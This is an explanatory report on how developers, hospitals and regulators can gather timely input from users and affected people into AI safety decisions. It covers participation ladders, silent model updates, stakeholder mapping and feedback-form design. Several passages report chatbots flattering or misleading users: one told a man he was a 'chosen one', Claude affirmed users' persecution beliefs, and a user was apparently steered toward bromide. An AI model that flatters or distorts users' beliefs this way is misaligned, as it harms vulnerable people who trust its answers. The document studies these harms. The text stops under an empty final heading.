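# Getting timely input from affected people into AI safety decisions

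## What affected-user input is and why its timing matters

Affected-user input is what people who use an AI system, or who live with its effects, tell the people who make decisions about it. It may be a complaint typed into a chatbot, a doctor's comment on a faulty AI-written note or the recommendation of a residents' panel. It counts as input into a safety decision when it can change, for example, which risks a developer tests for, what a system should refuse to do, whether a new version is released or whether a faulty one stays in service.

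Timing is a problem because developers keep changing AI systems after deployment (release for real use), while surveys, panels and public hearings can take months. Their results may come too late to help the people harmed, or describe a version the developer has already replaced.

### Users, affected people and other stakeholders

A user operates an AI system directly. An affected person is anyone the system has consequences for, whether or not they use it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) makes much the same distinction in *Appendix A*, which describes the roles people play around an AI system and says that affected individuals "do not necessarily interact with the deployed system". A stakeholder is any person or group with an interest in a decision, so the term also covers companies and regulators.

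A chatbot's user might be a man who asks it for advice every evening. His wife, who has watched it tell him for two weeks that he is a "chosen one", is an affected person even if she has never opened the app. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) describes a nearly identical case as something a relative should be able to report. The regulator that supervises the developer is a stakeholder.

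An AI scribe listens to a medical appointment and drafts the clinical note. The physician is the user, the patient is an affected person, and the hospital that pays for the tool is another stakeholder. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) analysed comments that physicians in a large US hospital system had left inside such a tool. Of the 390 safety-related comments, 72 concerned medication errors, such as misspelt drug names and wrong doses. If a physician overlooks a wrong dose, the error stays in the note, and the patient can't report it through a feedback box inside the physician's app.

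*Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor, 2025) traces the word "stakeholder" to a 1984 theory of corporate strategy, which defined it as anyone who can affect an organisation's purpose or be affected by it. Under that definition, a developer that has met its investors, its largest customers and two ministries can truthfully say it has consulted stakeholders without having heard from any affected people.

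### Degrees of influence

People can be heard without having a say in the decision. The usual way to distinguish the two comes from American city planning. *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) ranks eight kinds of participation by how much power citizens have over the result. Sherry Arnstein had advised the US government on citizen participation in Model Cities, a federal programme for poor neighbourhoods.

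She calls the two lowest rungs, manipulation and therapy, "non-participation". In manipulation, officials seat residents on a committee to win their endorsement. In therapy, officials treat residents' grievances as a fault in the residents to be cured. She groups the next three rungs, informing, consultation and placation, as tokenism. People receive information, give opinions or get a few seats on a board, but officials keep the right to decide. The top three rungs are partnership, delegated power and citizen control. Partners share decisions under rules that neither side can change alone. With delegated power, citizens hold most of the seats or a veto, and with citizen control they run the programme.

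Vetoes vary in strength. In Philadelphia, residents rejected the city's first draft of its Model Cities application and won five of the eleven seats on the policy committee. No plan could go to the city council until the residents' organisation had reviewed it and the two sides had settled their differences. The organisation also received more than $20,000 a month, which paid for its own planners and organisers. Federal law still left the final decision to the city council.

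For an AI system, release notes are informing, and a survey or feedback button is consultation. An advisory council whose advice the developer may set aside is placation. A patients' committee whose agreement a hospital needs before it switches on a new version of an AI scribe would be at least partnership. In *Co-Producing AI*, Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025) propose giving communities this kind of veto at every stage, including maintenance after launch. They based their design on a literature review and four workshops with twenty researchers, industry practitioners and civil-society advocates, so it is not yet evidence that vetoes work.

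Low rungs can still be useful. In Arnstein's example from Denver, planners assumed that residents who shopped at overpriced local stores needed consumer education. Residents explained that those stores gave credit and cashed welfare cheques, and the two sides agreed to set up credit institutions instead. This consultation changed the plan, but the planners could have ignored it. Arnstein also warned that neither citizens nor officials form a single bloc, and that a true ladder might have 150 rungs. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit, goes further in its draft guide *Stakeholder Engagement in the Context of AI*. It argues that different methods serve different goals and need not form a hierarchy. That seems right for much safety work. A physician who reports a wrong dose mainly needs somebody to read the report and fix the fault. The ladder matters more when the developer and the people affected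 disagree about what counts as a fault.

### Product testing and safety input

Companies often describe user testing as engagement with the public, but testing checks whether a feature works for the person using it. In the Partnership on AI's example, asking users which chatbot persona they like is user testing, whereas stakeholder engagement would also consider what might happen to people who come to depend on a persona for wellness advice. *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) applies a stricter criterion in its atlas of 131 participatory AI projects. It includes a project only if affected people, their representatives or frontline practitioners have a documented way to influence decisions, which rules out user testing without such influence.

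A change to ChatGPT shows why asking what users prefer is different from asking what could harm people. On 14 September 2026, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, new connections to a user's health data began to follow that user's general permission setting for plugins. By default, that setting lets ChatGPT use the data when relevant without asking each time. OpenAI said it made the change because more than 70% of Health users already chose this option. That is a good reason to save people a click, but it leaves open what could go wrong for users who had not chosen the option, or for a relative whose illness appears in the records. Users can still change the setting, and sensitive actions still need approval, but a count of preferences cannot show whether those protections are enough.

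### How a deployed system changes

The trained model is only one part of a chatbot. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts changes after launch into three layers. At the model layer, developers alter the weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model responds. The system layer is everything around the model: the system prompt (hidden instructions the model receives along with the user's words), content filters, tools, and the routing that selects which model answers. At the surface layer, a product can behave differently in the chatbot than in the programming interface that other companies build on.

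ChatGPT's release notes and a companion page, OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, supply dated examples.

| What changes | Example from ChatGPT | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | OpenAI updates GPT-5 Instant with training to recognise signs of distress better | 3 October 2025 |
| Hidden instructions | A new system prompt makes GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational | 22 January 2026 |
| Memory | Users can let temporary chats draw on stored memories | 27 August 2026 |
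| Tools | "Dots", agents that keep working between conversations through connected apps, start to reach some subscribers | 29 September 2026 |
| Price tier | Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise plans get GPT-6 Sol; Free and Go plans get GPT-6 Luna | 7 October 2026 |
| Retirement | GPT-4o leaves ChatGPT, 15 days after OpenAI gave the date | 13 February 2026 |

Each of these can invalidate a consultation held before launch. Suppose a panel had started on 20 January 2026 to judge how GPT-5.2 Instant talks to people in distress, and had delivered its findings eight weeks later, on 17 March. In between, OpenAI changed the system prompt (22 January), updated the model (10 February), announced GPT-5.3 Instant (3 March) and revised that model's tone (16 March). The findings would already have been four changes out of date. Faster consultation would not solve the problem of price tiers, because a panel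 of Plus subscribers in October would have tested a different model from the one free users had.

Release notes are only a rough guide to the pace of change. Many entries concern stickers or payment methods rather than safety, and some changes never appear in any notes. Abraham and Bucknall call a change "silent" when it materially affects behaviour and the provider does not disclose it. They checked the public documentation of nine model providers and found that only two flagged safety-relevant changes in their release notes. Seven of the nine ran both a chatbot and a programming interface, and none of those seven disclosed which dated version the chatbot was using. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used the same model name for ten documented releases over nineteen months. One person did the scoring and a second audited the evidence. The scores measure only what outsiders can see, but an outside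 panel has the same limited view and may have no way of knowing whether the system it judged is still running.

Organisations that build on somebody else's model also face this difficulty. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes how a provider's updates can break an application's formatting or safety limits without any change in version number. A hospital's AI scribe could therefore start behaving differently even though the hospital has changed nothing.

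Some of what people say before launch stays relevant. Patients who object to a company keeping recordings of their appointments have no reason to change their minds when a new model is released. But reports about how an AI system behaves, such as how often the scribe gets doses wrong or whether the chatbot flatters people who are unwell, go out of date. It would be sensible to ask people about their values at long intervals and about the system's behaviour continuously.

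Most participation does not work that way. An essay on the OECD's AI policy site, *To be truly participative, stakeholder involvement should follow an AI system's entire lifecycle*, cites a review of 80 participatory AI projects, the vast majority of which consulted communities on narrow details of implementation. It adds that even highly participatory processes often end once the system launches. *The urban right to AI* (2026) describes short engagements that rarely lead to rights after deployment, such as audits or a way to contest decisions. In Mushkani's atlas, governance is among the stages where participation occurs most often, but Mushkani added cases partly to broaden coverage of governance, so we can't tell from the atlas how common participation at that stage is.

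Dai, Raji and colleagues give two reasons to keep listening to affected people after launch. First, developers cannot foresee every way people will use a system, so some failures are discovered only by the people who experience them. Second, democratic consent is a continuing process that includes the power to withdraw it, and people consulted only once, before launch, cannot withdraw their consent to what the system later becomes.

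### What "real-time" means

No channel is instantaneous. "Real-time" input is better understood as a short total of three delays:

- the reporting delay, from the harm to somebody's report of it;
- the detection delay, from the report to the moment when someone recognises a problem with the system;
- the response delay, from that recognition to a change that protects people.

If a fault harms ten people a day and lasts 25 days, it harms 250 people, however the delay is split between reporting the fault and responding to it. The split matters for deciding which stage to speed up. For example, a better reporting form won't help an organisation that reads its reports only once a year.

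In the hospital scribe project, physicians could comment in the app at the point of care, which kept the reporting delay short. The researchers looked for patterns later, across comments from June 2024 to October 2025. Staff may have acted on single comments sooner, but the researchers didn't analyze the earliest ones for patterns until about a year after they were made. The long-term goal of Dai, Huang and colleagues is an automated system that spots safety signals as they arise.

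According to OpenAI's notes, the company unintentionally cut the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on problems in its "Extended" setting on 10 January 2026 and restored it on 4 February, 25 days later. The notes don't say when users first complained or when OpenAI discovered the mistake, so outsiders cannot tell whether most of that time passed before the first complaint, before the discovery, or before the fix. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of its o4-mini model within a week because automated monitoring had detected a rise in content flags, without needing a user report. Such monitoring is fast but detects only what its designers thought to measure. Users' public complaints led OpenAI to withdraw a ChatGPT update in April 2025.

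### Who runs a channel, and the main kinds

Dai, Raji and colleagues distinguish three possible operators. A developer that collects reports about its own product knows when each update went out and can change the system itself, so it can respond fastest. But it can also define the problem narrowly or ignore what it finds. An organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital with an AI scribe, can change its own rules for staff at once and press the supplier for a fix, but it does not control the product. An outside body, such as a regulator or a non-profit organisation, can bring legal or media pressure. But it has little information beyond the reports, and many such projects depend on grants and close when the funding ends.

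These operators draw on a handful of channels:

- Reporting tools in the product let people describe a problem at or near the moment they meet it.
- Public posts and usage records let analysts look for trouble that nobody has formally reported.
- Surveys, interviews and focus groups put a researcher's questions to selected people.
- Panels and citizens' assemblies bring people together to hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations; members of an assembly are chosen by lottery to mirror a population.
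- Regulators' complaint systems take grievances from the public and may oblige a company to answer.
- Incident databases collect cases of harm, mostly from news reports, across many AI systems.
- Flaw disclosure schemes and bug bounties invite outsiders to report specific defects for the developer to fix.

Few of these take people's reports, aggregate them (combine many reports to learn how the system behaves overall), and use the result to make a decision. As of June 2026, Dai, Raji and colleagues knew of no public system in mainstream use that did all of this for AI.

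## Working out who is affected and why they are left out

An organisation needs a list of the people its system affects before it can tell whom it has failed to hear. Users are easy to find because they usually have accounts. Other affected people are harder to find, and there is no standard method for finding them. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) identifies which communities to involve as a question that still needs research. The following steps are a reasonable start.

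### Listing the people a system affects

It helps to begin with one use of a system at one organisation. A tool that screens job applications for a single company affects a limited set of people, whereas the language model inside it may affect almost anyone. For the hiring tool, or any other single use, ask:

- Who operates the system? Here, the company's recruiters do.
- Whom does it score, describe or make decisions about? The applicants.
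- Who depends on those people? Their families, who lose income if the tool wrongly rejects a good candidate.
- Whose work does it change or replace? Perhaps that of the manager who used to read the applications.
- Whose data does it use, and what does that data reveal about other people? Kaminski and Malgieri (2025), in *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance*, point out that someone who gives a company their DNA also affects the privacy of their relatives.
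- Who could suffer from what somebody else does with it? A chatbot's user can have it write a false accusation against a neighbour who has never opened the app.

*ECHO* (2025), a framework for anticipating harms from biased AI, applies a similar exercise to a hiring tool and a bank's loan system. It separates active stakeholders, who specify, build or influence a system, from passive ones, who live with the results without contributing to them. Its stakeholder list for the loan system includes other banks and the applicants' families and friends, and names women and ethnic-minority applicants separately from applicants in general. Listing these groups separately is useful because a system can work well for the average applicant and still fail one group badly.

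The same list includes "society", which is too broad to help anyone decide whom to contact. Ajmani and colleagues raise this problem when they ask whether everyone is a stakeholder in a public-facing AI system. An organisation with limited time can rank the groups by how serious the harm could be and how hard the system is to avoid. It should also ask whether people would know that the system had harmed them. A woman whose application the software ranked low may never learn that the company used any software. She won't complain, so the company has to find people like her. Before settling on the list, the organisation should show it to several people from different groups and ask who is missing. It should repeat the exercise whenever the system gains a new use.

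### Checking the list against who has spoken

For each group, the organisation then writes down who spoke, what they had the power to change and what came of it. An invented company's record for its hiring tool might look like this:

| Group | Who spoke | What they could change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 12 recruiters, in usability tests | Screen layout | New layout |
| Applicants | Two recruitment consultants, on applicants' behalf | Wording of rejection emails | New wording |
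| Disabled applicants | Nobody | Nothing | None |
| Applicants' families | Nobody | Nothing | None |
| The manager the tool replaced | Nobody | Nothing | None |

The company has heard from two consultants, who may know a lot about applicants but aren't applicants themselves, so the record should mark them as stand-ins. Some empty rows matter more than others. The families' interests here are close to the applicants', so hearing from the applicants may be enough, but disabled applicants may face a problem that nobody else would notice. The company should write down its reason for leaving any row empty. Kaminski and Malgieri describe an early draft of California's privacy rules that would have required businesses to do something similar when they had not consulted outsiders about certain AI uses.

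Outside assessors can grade such a record. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) proposes grades for whether a team has worked out who benefits and who is harmed, and for how much of the input from "relevant stakeholders" reached final testing. The second grade depends heavily on the first, because if the invented company counted only recruiters as relevant, it could score full marks for using their input.

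### How often companies and researchers involve affected people

Kallina and colleagues compared official advice with company practice. They read 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, including governments, international bodies and charities but no private companies. Twenty-six of the organisations recommended involving stakeholders to spread decision-making power, and 22 recommended it to anticipate risks. The researchers then surveyed 130 AI practitioners, mostly about a particular system each had worked on, and interviewed ten of them.

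Of the practitioners surveyed, 32% said their system affected people who did not use it, but only 11% had involved any such people. This means at least about two-thirds of practitioners whose systems affected non-users had not involved any. Similarly, 28% said their system affected the general public, but only 4% had involved members of the public. By contrast, 58% had involved typical end-users.

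Kallina and colleagues also tested whether practitioners were more likely to involve a group when they expected to affect it, and found no significant difference. But only about 14 respondents had involved non-users, so the test could easily have missed a modest link. The sample was mostly male and based in the UK. The recruitment notices mentioned stakeholder involvement, which probably attracted people who favour it, so practice elsewhere may be worse.

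An earlier study, *Going public* (Groves, Peppin and colleagues, 2023), examined participation in commercial AI labs. Between September 2022 and January 2023, the researchers, who worked at the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body in London, interviewed nine people at these labs and three outside experts. They chose most of the interviewees for their known interest in participation, yet most could not say much about what their own company did. The method interviewees mentioned most often was consulting outsiders, generally specialists rather than members of the public. The researchers concluded that labs probably made little use of participation.

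Twelve interviews from that period cannot describe the industry in 2026. *To be truly participative* states that every major lab now runs some form of public consultation, but that these consultations seldom give people any power over the result. This criticism is based on the review of 80 projects by Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023) in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*.

Delgado and colleagues searched computing and AI conference papers for projects that used participatory methods to design an AI system. Two of them coded the 80 papers they selected, and the team interviewed 12 of the papers' authors. They counted what participants could influence:

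| Open to participants' influence | Projects out of 80 |
|---|---|
| The user interface, such as how the system explains its outputs | 80 |
| The system's scope and purpose | 8 |
| The model, its objectives or its decision thresholds | 8 |
| Whether to use AI at all | 0 |

The zero is partly a result of the method, since a project that had dropped AI was unlikely to be counted as an AI project. The other counts are harder to attribute to the method. Project leaders chose the participants in 74 of the 80 projects. Only 18 projects went back to the same people more than once, and three kept community members involved throughout. These were research projects whose teams had set out to be participatory. They are weak evidence about ordinary commercial products, whose teams may not have tried to involve affected people at all.

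### Why it happens

People most readily blame a lack of time and money. *To be truly participative* describes its author's work on a crisis-reporting project in Malawi in which travel, translation and payments to participants cost more than a typical AI development budget. University researchers told Delgado and colleagues that short grants and pressure to publish cut their projects short. One admitted starting with the people who were easiest to contact, which left out the groups the project was most meant to benefit. Large labs have more money, so for them cost is partly a matter of priorities. One lab employee told Groves and colleagues that making language models truthful would come before further participatory work.

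General-purpose models pose a different problem because they have no single affected group. One of the lab interviewees had gathered members of the public to discuss the benefits and harms of AI models in general. The discussion lacked focus, and the company saw no useful result. Product teams got clearer answers because participants could picture the product. *Participatory AI* (2025) cites research on a "participatory ceiling", a limit on how far communities can control general-purpose models. The researchers propose letting people shape a layer built on top of the model for one field. Patients might then help govern a hospital's AI scribe, though the developer would still decide how to train the underlying model.

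Secrecy before launch probably keeps people out too, but the evidence is indirect. A company that wants to hide a new model from competitors can show it only to people who agree to stay silent, so it can't hold an open hearing. In November 2026, the news site Axios cited more than two dozen sources familiar with discussions at Anthropic and OpenAI, who said that employees were asking whether some of the companies' internal models could be safe to release at all (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). The public learned of that debate because insiders talked to a journalist. Groves and colleagues also found that labs were secretive about participation itself. The labs had little reason to publish what they had tried, and one interviewee thought that the methods might count as intellectual property.

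Commercial incentives affect which people companies listen to. When Kallina and colleagues asked practitioners why they involved stakeholders, 58% chose understanding people's needs, 48% chose usability, and only 11% chose giving agency to the people their system affects. Eight of the ten interviewees said stakeholders' input could conflict with their employer's commercial interests. One had identified serious risks to a vulnerable group and found that managers cared only about the company's reputation: "when it's bad press and it's gonna affect our numbers, we'll do a bit". The same incentives can favour consultation when the law requires it. Only 28% of practitioners gave legal requirements as a motive, but those who did ranked it as their second most important.

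Even willing staff may not know how to involve affected people, because the field has no agreed methods. Groves and colleagues report that labs often had nobody in charge of participation and that few employees had worked with community groups. In the survey by Kallina and colleagues, only 7% of practitioners had used any tool to help them involve stakeholders. According to *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026), official frameworks recommend documentation and monitoring but rarely give a concrete way for a community's input to require a developer to make a change.

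The remaining cause is timing, on which the sources seem to disagree. *To be truly participative* criticizes participation for happening early and fading after launch. Kallina and colleagues found that it comes late, and eight of their ten interviewees said that most outside involvement took place once there was something to show. Both can be true if "early" means before launch and "late" means after managers have fixed the system's purpose. In *The urban right to AI*, too, the typical engagement begins only after others have set the objectives. People therefore tend to be consulted only during a narrow period in the middle. They can comment on a prototype, but they are not involved when the company decides to build the system or when the system changes after launch.

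### Consultation for show

Critics call it "participation washing" when an organisation claims to have included people without giving them any influence. A lab employee described an example to Groves and colleagues: "we talked to some Black people. And they said it's fine." On another project, the same employee's company had asked for the consultation to be redone, with a different answer. A practitioner interviewed by Kallina and colleagues also described pressure to get the answers that managers wanted. These two people's accounts show that the practice exists, but not how common it is.

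Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses a screening tool that scores calls about possible child abuse or neglect to help staff decide which families to investigate. The county deployed it after a four-year process that included competitive bidding, an outside ethical review and two evaluations, and presented this process as a model of responsible practice. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) compared the official documents with what researchers had heard from affected families. None of the documents recorded that officials had received, considered or even rejected the families' views. Officials may have heard those views in unrecorded meetings, but a family that objected to being scored at all has no way to find out whether anyone considered the objection.

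Some researchers defend small efforts. One told Delgado and colleagues that "when I say participatory, I mean two hours", and argued that this was better than nothing. That is fair if somebody uses what participants say, but less so if the organisation later cites those two hours as the community's approval, because the participants are then worse off than if nobody had asked them. Kaminski and Malgieri cite research showing that people judge an institution's legitimacy more by the fairness of its process than by the outcome. A well-run consultation can therefore win trust without changing anything, which makes it tempting to run one for show.

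The simplest safeguard is for the organisation to write down beforehand which answers would change its decision. If none would, it should call the event an information session. Afterwards it can publish what people asked for, what it did and why it refused the rest. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* proposes a "Participation Ledger" that would keep this kind of record across suppliers and over time.

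### What the public says it wants

In September 2026, pollsters questioned 1,502 registered US voters for a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a politician who had lost a race for Congress after the AI industry campaigned against him. Gold (2026) reports in *The public wants a say in AI development* that the main finding was agreement between Democrats and Republicans that the public should decide where AI goes next, "not billionaires in Silicon Valley". Half of the voters said AI was moving too fast.

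The sponsor had a political interest in the result. If the pollsters offered voters that same choice, the wording was also lopsided, because few people will side with billionaires against the public. A fairer question would have offered regulators, independent experts and panels of affected people as alternatives. The poll is decent evidence that voters of both parties distrust company control, but it doesn't show what kind of say they want.

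AI also came last among 13 issues the voters said they cared about. People can want a say and still not want to spend an evening on it, so low turnout at a consultation is poor evidence that nobody objects. Other polls measure worry more than a wish to take part. Castro cites a 2026 Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 57% of Americans opposed a data centre in their own community.

### Who should make safety decisions

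The case for leaving safety to experts is strongest for rare and catastrophic risks. Anthropic's testers check whether its models could help someone make a biological or nuclear weapon, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*. Few members of the public could judge such a test, and publishing the details might help an attacker. Developers also can't wait for affected people to describe the harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) warns that some of these harms could be irreversible, which would leave little chance to learn from them.

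But experts can estimate a risk without being entitled to decide how much of it other people should bear. Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many of the thresholds used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them measurably. In Allegheny County, the outside ethical reviewers saw serious problems in *not* using the most accurate tool available. Experts can judge how accurate a tool is, but a family may object to being scored even if the tool is accurate.

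Companies have a practical claim to making AI safety decisions, since they know their systems best and can change them fastest. But Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said in a *60 Minutes* interview in November 2025 that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and a few people making these decisions, and he called for regulation. When Anderson Cooper asked who had elected him and Sam Altman of OpenAI, he answered, "No one. Honestly, no one" (Fortune, 2025).

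He argued more broadly for democratic control in a post on X on 25 November 2026, which Castro quotes. He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up legitimacy or self-determination. He was answering an Axios story about handing decisions to AI systems, so the post does not address whether developers should consult their users, but it supports the view that elected governments should set the rules. They answer to everyone, including people who benefit from a system and people too busy to attend a consultation. A panel of affected people may speak for only some of them. *To be truly participative* concedes that gender, age and ethnicity influence who takes part in a community and whose views are taken seriously.

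The journalist Garrison Lovely replied within hours with an argument from consent. In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (Lovely, 2026), he argues that companies are racing to build machines that replace people, that "no one voted for this", and that no one would if they had the chance. That last claim is a guess. His objection is strong against companies deciding alone but weaker against elected governments, because large societies normally give consent by voting, and requiring everyone's agreement would let any one person block a useful system. Still, someone who votes every few years, with AI at the bottom of a list of 13 concerns, has not consented to a change made to a chatbot last week.

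The argument from local knowledge is that affected people know things the developer doesn't. Kallina and colleagues cite research on machine learning in clinics which found that most problems came from systems that fitted poorly with clinicians' needs and routines. Engineers are unlikely to discover that from a benchmark. This argument gives developers a reason to listen to affected people, but no reason to give up any power. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) calls for paid community bodies with authority over what developers of high-risk systems test and when they may deploy, and justifying that authority takes a further argument about power.

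One reason affected people are left out is a lack of accountability. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that leading labs define safety, judge whether they have met their own definition and interpret the results, while the people affected have no practical way to contest a deployment. Its example is Anthropic's revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own safety rules. Outside observers saw the revision as a significant weakening, and Anthropic made it without consulting affected people, safety researchers or governments.

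A regulator could correct this without giving affected people a vote, and a community veto could delay an urgent fix as easily as a harmful release. Kaminski and Malgieri suggest a less drastic right for groups to challenge a system already in use, with a real prospect of changing its design or stopping its use. They regard participation as necessary for accountability but not sufficient. Their position seems the most defensible for systems that change every few weeks. It leaves experts to test for weapons risks and legislatures to set limits, and it doesn't require every affected group to agree before each release. It does require somewhere for people to take complaints and someone with the power to act on them.

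## Building a way to report problems into the product

The product is a good place to collect complaints, because a person who has just read a bad answer already has it open. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) inspected 40 products with generative AI features and found that 32 asked users for feedback. But many of the forms were lightly adapted satisfaction surveys or bug reports that barely covered problems such as biased or offensive answers.

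### What a thumbs-up or thumbs-down can tell a safety team

A thumbs-down records that a user disliked an answer. It takes a second to give, so a developer can collect many of them. The developer can also link each one to a particular answer and model version. If thumbs-down votes on medical questions doubled the day after an update, the safety team would have good reason to examine that update.

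A thumbs-down vote doesn't show why the user was dissatisfied, though. The chatbot might have recommended a lethal dose, refused to recommend one, or given an answer that was too long. And a user who believes a wrong answer has no reason to press thumbs-down.

A thumbs-up is even less informative about safety, because people can like an answer that is bad for them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. In one pattern, Claude told users they were right to think relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting them. The tool flagged severe distortion of beliefs, the most common severe problem, in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

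Among conversations that users had rated, those the tool had flagged as moderately or severely risky got a thumbs-up more often than the baseline. Some users who sent messages written by Claude later regretted it ("it wasn't me"), but a rating given when they received the draft would not have reflected that regret.

The tool flagged potential harm rather than proven harm, and people who rate conversations may not be typical users. Even so, a safety team shouldn't treat a high approval rate as evidence that answers are safe, particularly if the developer also trains its models on those ratings. Ratings are more useful for deciding which conversations to examine first.

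### What ChatGPT's form encouraged

Written comments can explain a thumbs-up or thumbs-down vote, but the feedback form affects what people write. In May 2023, Cooper and Zafiroglu (*Constraining Participation*, 2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users, targeting people who had already sent feedback. Of the 526, 76% had used the thumbs buttons and 29% had written a comment. The commenters mostly wanted to help AI development, give feedback on their own use of the system or report a bug. Raising a social or ethical concern was the least common of the listed motives, although OpenAI had asked for reports of harmful outputs when it launched ChatGPT.

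Cooper and Zafiroglu argue that ChatGPT's feedback form encouraged quick, individual comments on performance and discouraged collective discussion. Users couldn't see each other's feedback, submit anything as a group or revise a comment later. The argument is plausible, but the survey didn't compare the form with another, so the respondents may simply have cared most about performance. Most were also young men, and many had experience with AI tools. OpenAI has since changed the form.

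Safety problems can go unreported when users don't discuss them with each other. One patient may dismiss a strange answer as a fluke, but a support group comparing answers could spot a pattern. A developer could let such a group file a single report with several transcripts attached.

### How Frik and colleagues studied feedback forms

Frik and colleagues carried out the most detailed study of how these forms should look. Two of them work at the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley, and the other two at eBay. The study had three stages.

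First, the researchers documented how the 32 products collected feedback. Ten were general AI tools such as ChatGPT and Claude, five were other companies' shopping features, 11 were features in other websites and apps, and six belonged to eBay. Next, 24 eBay experts in fields such as design, engineering, law and privacy rated the feedback tools of 12 products. Each expert rated three products on 11 criteria, such as how easy the button was to find. General AI tools did no better or worse than shopping features.

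The researchers then built a clickable prototype and tested it with 13 eBay buyers and sellers in one-hour video calls. Each participant watched a clip of an eBay AI feature, imagined a problem with it, such as a biased or inaccurate answer, and showed the researchers how they would report the problem to eBay. The researchers adjusted the design between sessions.

### Where the button goes

Several products hid their feedback button until the user hovered over an answer or pressed and held it. Some accepted feedback on the website but not in the mobile app. In the user tests, everyone noticed thumb icons placed directly below the answer.

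But when the imagined problem was serious, some participants didn't use the thumbs buttons, which they took for a voting tool. Instead, they searched the menus for a way to report the problem or contact customer support. This is probably the study's most important finding for safety, since the people with the worst problems may be the ones who skip the most visible button.

Frik and colleagues recommend two ways for users to report problems. The main one is a pair of high-contrast thumbs below the answer, with a bold label such as "Share feedback". The other is a "Report a problem" option in a menu. Putting a flag icon beside the thumbs confused some participants, who couldn't tell how it differed from a thumbs-down. A chatbot that often answers medical questions might still do better with "Report a problem" visible outside the menu, but its developer would need to test that.

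### What the form asks

Many existing forms listed problems to choose from. The lists always covered the quality of the answer but only sometimes covered harm, bias or offensive content, and some put these in a second menu. Others used jargon such as "overactive refusal", or let people choose only one problem.

The prototype listed eight problems and included a text box. Participants liked having both because they expected the list to get their feedback to the right staff and the text box to let them explain it. They took the label "unsafe" to mean physical danger and overlooked online threats such as harassment. They also doubted that they could tell whether something broke copyright or privacy law, so the researchers suggest the label "Potential legal, copyright, or privacy issue".

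The recommended form has six to eight choices with "Other" at the end, lets people select several, and has a text box large enough for a proper explanation. Everything beyond the vote is optional, because people who think they must write something may leave without voting. The researchers also advise keeping the categories for harm and bias even if few people choose them.

The researchers recommend merging several labels into "Offensive or biased" and "Inappropriate or harmful", which suits a marketplace better than a chatbot. A team responsible for medical answers should add a category for danger to health, because it needs to separate a crude joke from advice that could poison someone.

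### What the form attaches

A report is much more useful if it includes the conversation. Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'* describes a man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet. He said ChatGPT had told him that bromide could replace it, so he stopped using table salt and developed bromide poisoning. The doctors who published the case never obtained the conversation. The dates suggest he used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0, but the doctors wrote, in a passage quoted by The Jerusalem Post, that "we will never be able to know with certainty" what it told him.

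A developer that received this account could ask the model the same question again, but a different answer would prove little, because the model might have changed or the man's earlier messages might have led to the advice. The form should therefore attach the reported answer, the messages before it, the time and the exact model version.

For *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The developers wanted reports to include the model, its version, the user's location and whether the person had used the website, the programming interface or another company's product. Most of the reporting forms the researchers examined asked only for the model's name or left the rest to free text. Few patients know which version they are using, so the software should fill it in.

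### Privacy

Many of the products in the eBay study didn't explain what data they sent with feedback or who would see it. Some showed a privacy notice only after sending the vote. Most of the 13 participants weren't worried about this, and several wanted eBay to know who they were so it could contact them. But only two mentioned that the company might also collect details such as their location or purchase history.

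People are likely to be more careful about sharing a conversation on their health than one on a second-hand camera. Frik and colleagues recommend a short notice beside the Submit button, with a link to a page specifically about feedback data. For medical conversations, it would also be sensible to show people exactly what they are about to send and let them delete parts of it. The developer should ask separately for permission to train models on the conversation, so that people can report a danger without agreeing to this.

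Anonymous reports protect people who fear embarrassment or retaliation, but staff can't ask those people follow-up questions. Longpre and colleagues make contact details optional in their form and explain why providing them is useful, which seems a reasonable compromise.

### Reaching people who don't use the product

A report button beside a chatbot's answers doesn't help people who are affected by an AI product but don't use it, such as a user's worried wife or a patient whose doctor uses an AI scribe. The simplest alternative is a public web page where anyone can report a problem without an account. The developer can link to it from its help pages, and a hospital can print the address on appointment letters. Patients should also be able to report a problem by phone or to a receptionist.

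The public form has to accept approximate dates and "I don't know", because a relative will rarely have a transcript. Staff should never reveal a user's conversations to the person reporting, since somebody could file a report to find out what an ex-partner has been telling a chatbot. Staff can instead test the system themselves and, where appropriate, ask the user for permission to look at the conversation.

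### What the reporter hears back

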